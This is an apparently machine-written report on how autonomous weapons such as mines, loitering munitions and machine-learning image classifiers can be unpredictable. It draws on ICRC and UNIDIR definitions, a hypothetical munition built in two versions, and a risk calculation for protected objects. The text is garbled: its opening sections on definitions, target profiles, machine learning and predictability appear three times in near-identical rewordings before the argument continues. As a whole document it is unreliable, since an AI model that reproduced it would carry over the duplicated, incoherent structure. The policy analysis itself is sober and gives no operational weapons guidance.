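# Kinds of unpredictability in autonomous weapons and which ones machine learning adds

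## What it means to call a weapon unpredictable

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Examples range from landmines to drones with image-recognition software. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Critics often call autonomous weapons unpredictable, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

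The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban "unpredictable autonomous weapons". An ICRC official quoted in Al-Monitor (2026) explained that the operators of such weapons cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric went further in a 2023 joint appeal, describing machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

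An operator can fail to anticipate a strike because she does not know what the weapon will encounter, or because nobody knows how its software will respond. Someone who lays a landmine does not know what will pass over it, but has little doubt about what it will do when a tank does. A ban based on the first kind of unpredictability would cover every autonomous weapon in service, which the ICRC official expressly did not want, while a ban on opaque software would not cover landmines.

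### The weapon and its target profile

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls a target profile. The profile can include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals.

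For an anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuze, the profile is a weight. Anything that presses on the plate with more than, say, 150 kilograms fits, whether it is a tank or a loaded tractor. For an anti-radar loitering munition, the profile is a set of stored limits on the frequency and timing of radar pulses. The munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, receives radar signals through an antenna, and dives on the source when the pulses fall within those limits. The ICRC counts mines and "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Many loitering munitions do not meet the definition because they only fly themselves, or lock on to a target that an operator has already picked.

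The CCW's expert group has worked towards a similar characterisation. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a human has set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's 2026 session, the chair explained that the characterisation also covers a weapon that is given only a class of targets and itself determines which members of the class to engage.

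Mines are a useful comparison because they have a target profile but almost no software, so any uncertainty that a mine shares with a modern drone cannot come from the drone's software. Some people object to grouping mines with autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports a distinction between an "automated" function, such as a mine going off or not, and an "autonomous" one that involves a choice between targets, but the ICRC found no clear technical line between them. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), make a related distinction in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* between autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence, its ability to determine the best course of action.

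### What machine learning is

Autonomous weapons need not use artificial intelligence, as the ICRC notes in its plain-language definitions. Those that do usually use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

Suppose developers want software that recognises radar vehicles in photographs. They collect perhaps a hundred thousand photographs as training data, and people label each one "radar vehicle" or "other". The software is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns the brightness values of a photograph into a score between 0 and 1. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random, so the first scores are worthless. During training, a program calculates the error between each score and its label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would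 have made the error smaller. It repeats this millions of times. In symbols, the network is a function f(x, w) of a photograph x and weights w, and training searches for values of w that make the average error over the training photographs small. The developers then choose a threshold, say 0.95, above which a score counts as a match.

People choose the examples, the form of the network and the measure of error, and fitting sets the weights. AI Engineer's *Machine Learning Fundamentals* notes that checking a learned predictor takes statistical evidence on relevant new cases, in addition to the checks that would be enough for a written rule. It also notes that learning does not make a program random, since a fitted model can return the same output every time it receives the same input. Any difficulty in predicting such a network therefore has a cause other than randomness.

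A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change once it is in the field. Other networks keep learning from what they encounter on missions. The ICRC's 2018 report calls the first approach offline learning and the second online learning. The choice makes a large difference to testing. A test team can show a frozen network ten thousand new pictures and know that the same network will be deployed. If the weights keep changing, the test results describe only an earlier version of the network.

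### One munition in two versions

An imaginary loitering munition is built in two versions with the same airframe, warhead and orders. An operator launches it towards a square area ten kilometres on a side, where it circles for up to two hours and dives on the first thing that matches its target profile. These numbers are also imaginary.

The radar-rule version carries an antenna and a rule that a programmer wrote, short enough to print on a card. It dives if, for three seconds, the signal's frequency stays between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz and the pulses arrive every 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds.

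The image-classifier version carries a camera and a frozen network trained on photographs of radar vehicles. It dives if the network's score stays above 0.95 for three seconds. A card for this version would have to list the threshold and tens of millions of weights, and nobody could tell from reading it which images would score above the threshold.

### Predictability, reliability and understandability

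A 2018 ICRC report defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will likely function in given circumstances of use and what effects will likely result. It defines reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon functions as intended.

A weapon can have either reliability or predictability without the other. Suppose that in tests 98 of every 100 dives by the image-classifier version hit a radar vehicle. From this reliability figure, a commander can expect about two wrong dives in a hundred, but can't tell which two or what they will hit. A mine whose fuze always jams below minus twenty degrees is useless in a hard winter, yet perfectly predictable to anyone who knows about the fuze. Arthur Holland Michel, the UNIDIR researcher who wrote the 2021 report *Known Unknowns* on data problems, described the failure modes of autonomous systems in a UNIDIR announcement as "wide, inevitable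 and unforeseeable". People can be sure that a system will sometimes fail and still not know how. He also held that this sets autonomous systems apart from all other complex weapons. That claim seems too broad if autonomous systems include pressure mines, whose few ways of failing are well known.

Understandability is how far a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does, so it may differ between the designer and the operator. UNIDIR (2021) says that AI should do what people expect of it and do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one of these demands without the other. A technician who has flown the image-classifier version five hundred times over the same desert range may predict its dives well without knowing what in the picture raises the score. *Practical Judgment* similarly separates opacity from autonomy.

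## What it means to call a weapon unpredictable

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after a person activates it. The category ranges from landmines to drones with image-recognition software. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Critics often call autonomous weapons unpredictable, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

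The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban "unpredictable autonomous weapons". An ICRC official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) explained that the operators of such weapons cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they use. In a 2023 joint appeal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric went further and described machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

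An operator may fail to anticipate a strike because she does not know what the weapon will encounter, or because nobody knows how its software will respond. Someone who lays a landmine does not know what will pass, but has little doubt about what the mine will do when a tank drives over it. A ban on weapons with opaque software would therefore not cover landmines, but a ban on any weapon whose operator cannot know what it will encounter would cover every autonomous weapon in service, which the ICRC official expressly did not want.

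### The weapon and its target profile

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors pick up something that fits a description. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls this description a target profile. The profile is general and might include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals.

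For an anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuze, the profile is a weight. Anything that presses on the plate with more than, say, 150 kilograms fits, whether it is a tank or a loaded tractor. An anti-radar loitering munition has a more detailed profile. This small aircraft carries a warhead, circles over an area, receives radar signals through an antenna, and dives on the source when the frequency and timing of the pulses fall within stored limits. The ICRC counts mines and "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. A loitering munition that only flies itself, or locks on to a target that an operator has already picked, does not meet the definition.

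The CCW's expert group has worked towards a similar characterisation. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's 2026 session, the chair explained that the characterisation also covers a weapon that receives only a class of targets and itself determines which members of the class to engage.

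Mines are worth including with autonomous weapons because they have a target profile but little or no software, so any uncertainty a mine shares with a modern drone cannot be specific to the drone's software. Some people object to including them, and the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports a distinction between an "automated" function, such as a mine going off or not, and an "autonomous" one that involves a choice between targets. However, the ICRC found no clear technical line between the two. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, makes a related distinction between autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence, its ability to determine the best course of action.

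### What machine learning is

Autonomous weapons do not have to use artificial intelligence, as the ICRC notes in its plain-language definitions. When they do, the technique at issue is usually machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following conditions a programmer wrote.

Suppose developers want software that recognises radar vehicles in photographs. They collect perhaps a hundred thousand pictures as training data, and people label each one "radar vehicle" or "other". The software is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns the brightness values of a picture into a score between 0 and 1. The numbers the network multiplies by in these steps are its weights. They start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, a program compares each score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction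 that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The network is a function f(x, w) of a picture x and weights w, and training is a search for values of w that make the average error over the training pictures small. The developers then choose a threshold, say 0.95, above which a score counts as a match.

People choose the examples, the form of the network and the measure of error, and the fitting process sets the weights. AI Engineer's *Machine Learning Fundamentals* notes that checking a learned predictor takes statistical evidence from relevant new cases, in addition to the checks that would be enough for a written rule. It also notes that learning does not make a program random. A fitted model can return the same output every time it receives the same input, so if such a network is hard to predict, randomness is not the reason.

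A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change once it is in the field. Other networks keep learning from what they encounter on their missions. The ICRC's 2018 report calls the first approach offline learning and the second online learning. A test team can show a frozen network ten thousand new pictures, and the network later deployed will be the one they tested. When a network keeps learning in the field, its weights change and the test results describe only an earlier version of it.

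### One munition in two versions

Suppose an imaginary loitering munition is built in two versions with the same airframe, warhead and orders. In this example, whose figures are also invented, an operator launches the munition towards a square area ten kilometres on a side, where it circles for up to two hours and dives on the first thing that matches its target profile.

The radar-rule version carries an antenna and follows a rule that a programmer wrote, short enough to print on a card. It dives if, for three seconds, the signal's frequency stays between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz and its pulses arrive every 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds.

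The image-classifier version carries a camera and a frozen network trained on photographs of radar vehicles. It dives if the network's score stays above 0.95 for three seconds. A card for this version would have to list the threshold and tens of millions of weights, and nobody could tell from reading it which pictures would score above the threshold.

### Predictability, reliability and understandability

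In a 2018 report, the ICRC defined predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will likely function in given circumstances of use and what effects will likely result. It defined reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon functions as intended.

A reliable weapon can still be unpredictable. Suppose that 98 of every 100 test dives by the image-classifier version hit a radar vehicle. From this reliability figure, a commander can expect about two wrong dives in a hundred, but cannot tell which two or what they will hit. Conversely, a mine whose fuze always jams below minus twenty degrees is useless in a hard winter, but predictable to anyone who knows about the fuze. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote UNIDIR's 2021 report *Known Unknowns* on data problems in military systems, described the failure modes of autonomous systems in a UNIDIR announcement as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".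 One can be sure that a system will sometimes fail without knowing how. He also held that this sets autonomous systems apart from other complex weapons. That claim seems too broad if autonomous systems include pressure mines, whose few ways of failing are well known.

Understandability is how far a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does, so it may differ between the designer and the operator. UNIDIR (2021) says that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one of these demands without the other. A technician who has flown the image-classifier version five hundred times over the same desert range may predict its dives well without knowing what in the picture raises the score. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* (2026) discusses how opacity does different damage in different places.

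## What it means to call a weapon unpredictable

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. These weapons range from landmines to drones with image-recognition software. Governments have discussed limits on them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Critics often call autonomous weapons unpredictable, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

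The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban "unpredictable autonomous weapons". An ICRC official quoted in Al-Monitor (2026) explained that these are weapons whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they use. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) covers a joint appeal made that year, in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric went further, describing machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software".

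An operator can fail to anticipate a strike because she does not know what the weapon will encounter, or because nobody knows how its software will respond. Someone who lays a landmine does not know what will come down the road, but has little doubt about what the mine will do when a tank rolls over it. A ban based on the first kind of unpredictability would cover every autonomous weapon in service, which the ICRC official expressly did not want, while a ban on opaque software would not cover the landmine.

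### The weapon and its target profile

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors pick up something that fits a description. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls this description a target profile. The profile is general and may include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals.

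For an anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuze, the profile is a minimum weight, say 150 kilograms, which a loaded tractor can meet as well as a tank. An anti-radar loitering munition has a more detailed profile. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a radar source when the frequency and timing of the pulses fall within stored limits. The ICRC counts mines and "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Other loitering munitions do not meet the definition because they only fly themselves or lock on to a target that an operator has already picked.

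The CCW's expert group has worked towards a similar characterisation. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's 2026 session, the chair explained that a weapon also fits the characterisation if it receives only a class of targets and itself determines which members to engage.

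A mine is a useful comparison with newer autonomous weapons, although some people object to grouping them together. It has a target profile but little or no software, so any uncertainty it shares with a modern drone cannot be peculiar to the drone's software. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports a distinction between an "automated" function, such as a mine going off or not, and an "autonomous" one that involves a choice between targets, but the ICRC found no clear technical line between them. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, makes a related distinction between autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence, its ability to determine the best course of action.

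### What machine learning is

The ICRC notes in its plain-language definitions that autonomous weapons need not use artificial intelligence. When they do, the technique at issue is usually machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

Suppose developers want software that recognises radar vehicles in photographs. They collect training data, perhaps a hundred thousand pictures, and people label each one "radar vehicle" or "other". The software is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns the brightness values of a picture into a score between 0 and 1. Some of these steps multiply by numbers called weights, which are random at first, so the early scores are worthless. During training, a program compares each score with the label, calculates the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction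 that would have reduced it. The program repeats this many thousands of times to make the average error over the training pictures small. The developers then choose a threshold, say 0.95, above which a score counts as a match.

People choose the examples, the form of the network and the measure of error, and the fitting produces the weights. AI Engineer's *Machine Learning Fundamentals* adds that checking a learned predictor takes statistical evidence on relevant new cases, as well as the checks that would be enough for a written rule. It also points out that learning does not make a program random. A fitted model can return the same output every time it receives the same input, and if such a model is hard to predict, randomness is not the reason.

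A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change once it is in the field. Other networks keep learning from what they encounter on missions. The ICRC's 2018 report calls these two approaches offline and online learning. A test team can show a frozen network ten thousand new pictures and know that the same network will be deployed, but test results for a network that keeps learning apply only to an earlier version of it.

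### One munition in two versions

Two versions of a hypothetical loitering munition have the same airframe, warhead and orders. An operator launches either version towards a square area ten kilometres on a side, where it circles for up to two hours and dives on the first thing that matches its target profile. The figures are also hypothetical.

The radar-rule version carries an antenna and a rule that a programmer wrote, short enough to print on a card. It dives if, for three seconds, the signal's frequency stays between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz and the pulses arrive every 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds.

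The image-classifier version carries a camera and a frozen network trained on photographs of radar vehicles. It dives if the network's score stays above 0.95 for three seconds. A card for this version would have to list the threshold and tens of millions of weights, and nobody could tell from reading it which pictures would pass.

### Predictability, reliability and understandability

In a 2018 report, the ICRC defined predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will likely function in given circumstances of use and of its likely effects. It defined reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon functions as intended.

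A weapon can be reliable or predictable without being both. Suppose that in tests 98 of every 100 dives by the image-classifier version hit a radar vehicle. From this reliability figure, a commander can expect about two wrong dives in a hundred, but can't tell which two they will be or what they will hit. A mine whose fuze always jams below minus twenty degrees is useless in a hard winter, but its failure is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows about the fuze. In a UNIDIR announcement, Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the institute's 2021 report *Known Unknowns* on data problems in military systems, described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". One can be sure that a system will sometimes fail without knowing how. He also held that this sets autonomous systems apart from other complex weapons, which seems too broad if autonomous systems include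 pressure mines, whose few ways of failing are well known.

Understandability is how far a particular person can grasp why a system does what it does, so it may differ between the designer and the operator. UNIDIR (2021) pairs the demand that AI do what people expect with the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one without the other. For example, a technician who has flown the image-classifier version five hundred times over the same desert range may predict its dives well without knowing what in the picture raises the score. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats opacity and autonomy as separate properties that become dangerous in combination: opaque identification software inside a weapon that engages whatever the software marks as a threat could lead to mistaken strikes that nobody foresaw and perhaps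 nobody could have foreseen.

Policy documents vary in how carefully they distinguish these words. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, groups explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability under the heading of transparency. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the UN expert group's draft of July 2026 lists predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as requirements. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) asks what "predictability" requires and expresses doubt that focusing on it will prevent awful outcomes. The doubt has some merit, because an owner can aim an entirely predictable weapon at a crowded market. But the question of what predictability requires does have answers, and several people have tried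 to give them.

### Earlier attempts to sort the meanings

UNIDIR published Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* in September 2020. In its announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR complained of "significant ambiguity" over what makes an intelligent system predictable or understandable. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists a common taxonomy as the first of the study's five proposals. Holland Michel separates three senses of predictability.

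Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing, earlier use or training. If 98 per cent of the image-classifier version's dives were correct on the test range and 98 per cent are correct in combat, its technical predictability is high. If the figure drops to 80 per cent over snow, its technical predictability is low. In both cases, the percentages do not identify which flights will go wrong.

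Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's individual actions on a mission. Even if the radar-rule version performs exactly as it did in tests, its operator cannot tell whether it will dive after five minutes or never, because that depends on whether and when an enemy crew switches on its radar.

Predictability of effects is how well the consequences of using a weapon can be foreseen, given both the system and its surroundings. An operator may foresee that a munition will dive on a known radar but not that the strike will start a fire, because a fuel truck has parked beside the radar since the last reconnaissance picture. Spazian and colleagues, summarising UNIDIR's findings, add that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it varies with the environment and with what the people involved can understand. A manufacturer therefore cannot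 permanently certify a munition as "predictable".

The ICRC had made a different distinction two years earlier. It said that all autonomous weapons create some uncertainty about exactly when, where "and/or why" an attack will take place. The user specifies a target signature, such as a type of armoured vehicle, along with an area and a time period, but does not know which vehicle the weapon will attack, or exactly where or when. Machine learning in the targeting function adds what the ICRC called "inherent unpredictability".

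In its executive summary, the ICRC raised the question of inherent unpredictability about machine learning in general. In the detailed discussion, it applied the words "inherently unpredictable" only to systems that continue to learn after testing. Of other learned systems, it said only that people have limited means of examining them and that checking them gets harder as the inputs grow more complex. The ICRC's 2026 paper similarly covers concerns about opaque weapons of every sort, but its example is machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. The argument about continued learning is strong, but it does not apply to the image-classifier version, whose weights are frozen. If frozen networks are also fundamentally unpredictable, as Guterres and Spoljaric's wording implies, a different argument is needed to show it.

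Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system ..." Their definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. An output that follows logically from how the system works is still unpredictable if nobody could foresee it at the time of deployment. For example, the image-classifier version might correctly dive on a real radar vehicle that is under netting, half hidden by a barn and seen from an angle no tester tried, though nobody could have said beforehand that it would. Taddeo and colleagues also describe outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted. A dive on a disarmed radar vehicle outside a museum would be one, since the classifier has recognised the object correctly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the definition to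 language models that advise commanders, even when they function as designed.

Taddeo and colleagues' definition improves on error rates, because eliminating every mistake would not make a weapon predictable in their sense. But the definition is broad and does not distinguish between different causes of unpredictability. A dive can be unforeseen because nobody knew the vehicle was behind the barn, or because nobody knew how the network would score the vehicle.

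### Situational uncertainty, system unpredictability and interaction effects

A simple way to separate them is to ask what information would remove the uncertainty.

Situational uncertainty is the user's ignorance of exactly when, where and against whom or what an activated weapon will strike. The operator of the radar-rule version lacks only knowledge of the situation. If she had a complete list of every signal that will reach the antenna over the next two hours, she could work out the dive with her card and a pencil.

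System unpredictability is the inability to foresee how the weapon's own software will respond to a given input. Even if the operator of the image-classifier version had every picture the camera would take, she could not predict the dive by looking at them. If the network is frozen, running the pictures through a copy of it would give her the answer, but nobody has the exact pictures before a real mission.

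Interaction effects arise when several systems act on each other, and nobody can predict them by studying one system alone. Suppose the enemy fields an automatic decoy that transmits whenever it detects a small aircraft overhead, and its signal happens to fall within the radar-rule version's limits. When the munition arrives, the decoy transmits, and the signal makes the munition dive. Each machine follows a rule short enough to fit on a card, but an engineer who knows only one of the rules cannot predict the dive.

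The older terms fit these kinds as follows.

| Term | Kind it mainly concerns | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical predictability (Holland Michel) | System | Tracks overall performance, so single outputs can surprise people even when it is high |
| Operational predictability (Holland Michel) | Situational | Also suffers when nobody knows how the software will respond |
| Predictability of effects (Holland Michel) | All of them | Includes what happens after the strike, such as a spreading fire |
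| Uncertainty about when, where and why (ICRC) | Situational | "Why" can also point to the software |
| Inherent unpredictability (ICRC) | System | Clearest for weapons that learn after fielding |
| What will an AI system do? (Taddeo and colleagues) | System | Also takes in the situation and other systems |

When a mine or the radar-rule version strikes, the reason (the ICRC's "why") is always that a known condition held, and the only uncertainty is which object met it. With a network, the condition itself may be obscure. The ICRC also uses "interaction" in two senses. In 2018 it traced unpredictability to the weapon's design, its environment, or the interaction of the two, which includes something as ordinary as fog on a lens. Its 2026 paper warns of unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, and the decoy is an example of this second kind. Spazian and colleagues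 report that hidden interactions may be more likely where systems rely on machine learning, but the decoy case does not require it.

### The rule-based comparison

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and non-adaptive, and finds that both policy and machine-learning research poorly define the line between these and AI-powered weapons. The rule-based comparison is a way to draw that line one uncertainty at a time. It is a thought experiment devised for this report, not an ICRC or UNIDIR procedure, and consists of replacing the learned part of a weapon with a written rule of equal average accuracy while leaving everything else unchanged. Any uncertainty that this removes came from the learning, and the user of the written rule would face the rest just as much.

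The two versions of the munition must be equally accurate, because comparing a careless rule with an excellent network, or the reverse, would mostly show which developer had done the better job. In this example, both versions pick the wrong object in two dives out of a hundred. When the rule replaces the network, the operator still doesn't know whether the dive will come at 10.05 or 11.40, but her engineer can now list the inputs that trigger a dive, because they are on the card.

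This method is limited, however, because the two versions may not be usable against the same targets. The radar-rule version can strike only radars that are transmitting. If a crew switches off its radar, the antenna can no longer detect it, but the camera still can. For vehicles that don't transmit, there may be no written rule about as accurate as the classifier, since the difficulty of writing one is a main reason for training a network. In those cases the equal accuracy is hypothetical, and the realistic alternative to the classifier may be a human operator or no strike.

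The two versions also use different sensors. Fog blinds the camera but doesn't affect the antenna, and machine learning is not the cause of that difference. Using a network trained on radar pulses instead of photographs would hold the sensor constant. The comparison is most reliable for a target that both versions can detect, a transmitting radar in plain view. Even then, "average accuracy" depends on which places are included in the average. Two versions that err equally often above a desert may differ considerably above a town.

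## Not knowing when, where or whom a weapon will strike

Before launching the radar-rule munition, an operator sets the target profile, the ten-kilometre square and the two hours. The surroundings then determine when, where and whom it strikes within those limits.

The user of an autonomous weapon cannot foresee the strike because she has delegated the choice of target to the weapon. If she knew which vehicle to hit and where it was, she could aim an ordinary missile at it. The ICRC's 2026 paper gives the same explanation, which applies to weapons with and without artificial intelligence.

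### What older weapons leave open

A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine knows its location to within a metre, but not which vehicle will set it off, or whether that will happen tomorrow or years after the war. The fuze's weight threshold reduces this uncertainty a little, but most of the reduction has to come from precautions around the mine. An amended CCW protocol of 1996 sets out several, including fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active.

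Sea mines can have a much narrower target profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of government representatives and independent experts, describes the Mark 60 CAPTOR, which is tethered to the seabed and launches a torpedo when it detects the stored signature of a submarine. The signature excludes most civilian ships. The time of an attack is much less certain, because nobody can communicate with the mine once it is in place. Some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until the battery dies.

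A sensor-fused munition is a shell or bomb that releases submunitions over an area. Each submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires at a vehicle that fits its target profile. The user knows roughly which minute this will happen and which patch of ground the sensors will cover, perhaps a few hundred metres across, but may not know which vehicle the submunitions will hit or whether a civilian lorry has just driven in. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts such weapons from its ban only if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object. The submunitions must also be able to destroy or deactivate themselves, so that one that finds no target does not remain on the ground as a hazard, like a mine.

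Ship defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx shoot down incoming missiles. The crew does not know when missiles will come, from which direction, or how many. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) write in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that these guns have still raised relatively few objections because they stay in a fixed position, the user is beside them, and their targets are projectiles in the sky. The position is not strictly fixed, since the warship moves, but the crew travels with the gun and can switch it off if the surroundings change.

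The main remaining worry is hitting civilian or friendly aircraft. A related American system, C-RAM, defends military bases against rockets and mortar shells. According to the ICRC's 2016 report, its computer receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flight paths and calculates the zones in which it may fire. A speaker at the meeting said nobody had reported collateral damage from it in 11 years. Another speaker described the Israeli Iron Dome as almost 90 per cent effective but said it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Some participants doubted that a person could intervene in time at such speeds. If they are right, the limits the crew sets before switching the system on matter more than the crew's ability to switch it off.

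The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar loitering munition, leaves its user the least certain of when, where and what it will strike. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, report that it can stay in the air for nine hours and searches an area designated by its operator. The user may know that the enemy has radars in the area without knowing which one will transmit, from where or when. The frequency bands and the boundary of the area limit the possible targets. If the radar shuts down during the attack, the Harpy can abort and resume searching, and the user again doesn't know when or where it will strike.

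### The same uncertainty with and without machine learning

The Harpy's developers began work on it in the 1980s, long before small drones had modern image recognition. Its manufacturer later built the Harop, which has a camera and a data link so that an operator can watch the video, pick a target and still call off the attack. At launch, the operator may know no more about what the weapon will hit than a Harpy operator does, but she knows by the time it strikes. Her choice of target removes the uncertainty without any advance in recognition software.

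Machine learning is also common in weapons that leave the choice of target to a person. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision, which can memorise the image of a target and stay locked on to it as it moves. In 2026 Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, tested such systems from seven manufacturers. The drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six manufacturers passed. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok* (2026), a Czech news report on the tests, adds that successful hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The pilot still decides when to activate the autonomous mode and knows which target the drone is chasing, although the drone may miss.

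Some newer drones use machine learning to recognize targets and also select them without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that wreckage from Russian Molniya drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia contained a camera and a small computer but no antenna for an operator's commands. Weapons therefore exist with both learned recognition and delegated selection, with either one alone, and with neither.

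| | A person picks the target | The weapon picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| No machine learning reported | Harop | Harpy |
| Machine learning | Drones in the Brave1 tests | Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia |

Situational uncertainty at the moment of the strike is high in the right-hand column and low in the left-hand column, regardless of row.

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They still concluded that sensor-based targeting on some of these mobile, long-endurance weapons appears to have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom force is used. If so, machine learning cannot be the main cause of this added unpredictability.

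However, manufacturers advertise most of these munitions as requiring an operator's approval before a strike, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that how crews really use them cannot be determined from public sources. An operator who inspects each target before approving it knows where the munition is about to strike, so Bode and Watts's conclusion is strongest for weapons like the Harpy and for crews who approve every target shown on the screen.

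### How area, time and target type change the odds

A simple calculation shows how much the user's limits matter. Suppose that some protected objects, which an attacker may not strike, match the munition's profile, as a civilian weather radar on a lorry might. These matching objects appear at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour, which is one an hour over 100 square kilometres. The munition searches 10 square kilometres for 2 hours.

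The expected number of such objects is the rate times the area times the time, or 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. To find the chance of meeting at least one, imagine dividing the search into 1,000 equal slices, each with a 0.0002 chance of containing an object. The chance that every slice is empty is 0.9998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 0.82. With ever finer slices this becomes exp(−0.2), so the general formula is

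P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rate × area × time),

and here it gives 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 per cent.

| Search | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5 km² for 2 hours | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5 km² for 1 hour | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 km² for 9 hours, the Harpy's endurance | 0.9 | 59% |
| 100 km² for 2 hours, the operator's full square | 2 | 86% |

A narrower target profile works the same way. If a stricter frequency limit excluded three-quarters of the civilian radars, the rate would fall to 0.0025 and the original search would carry a risk of 5 per cent, the same result as halving both the area and the time.

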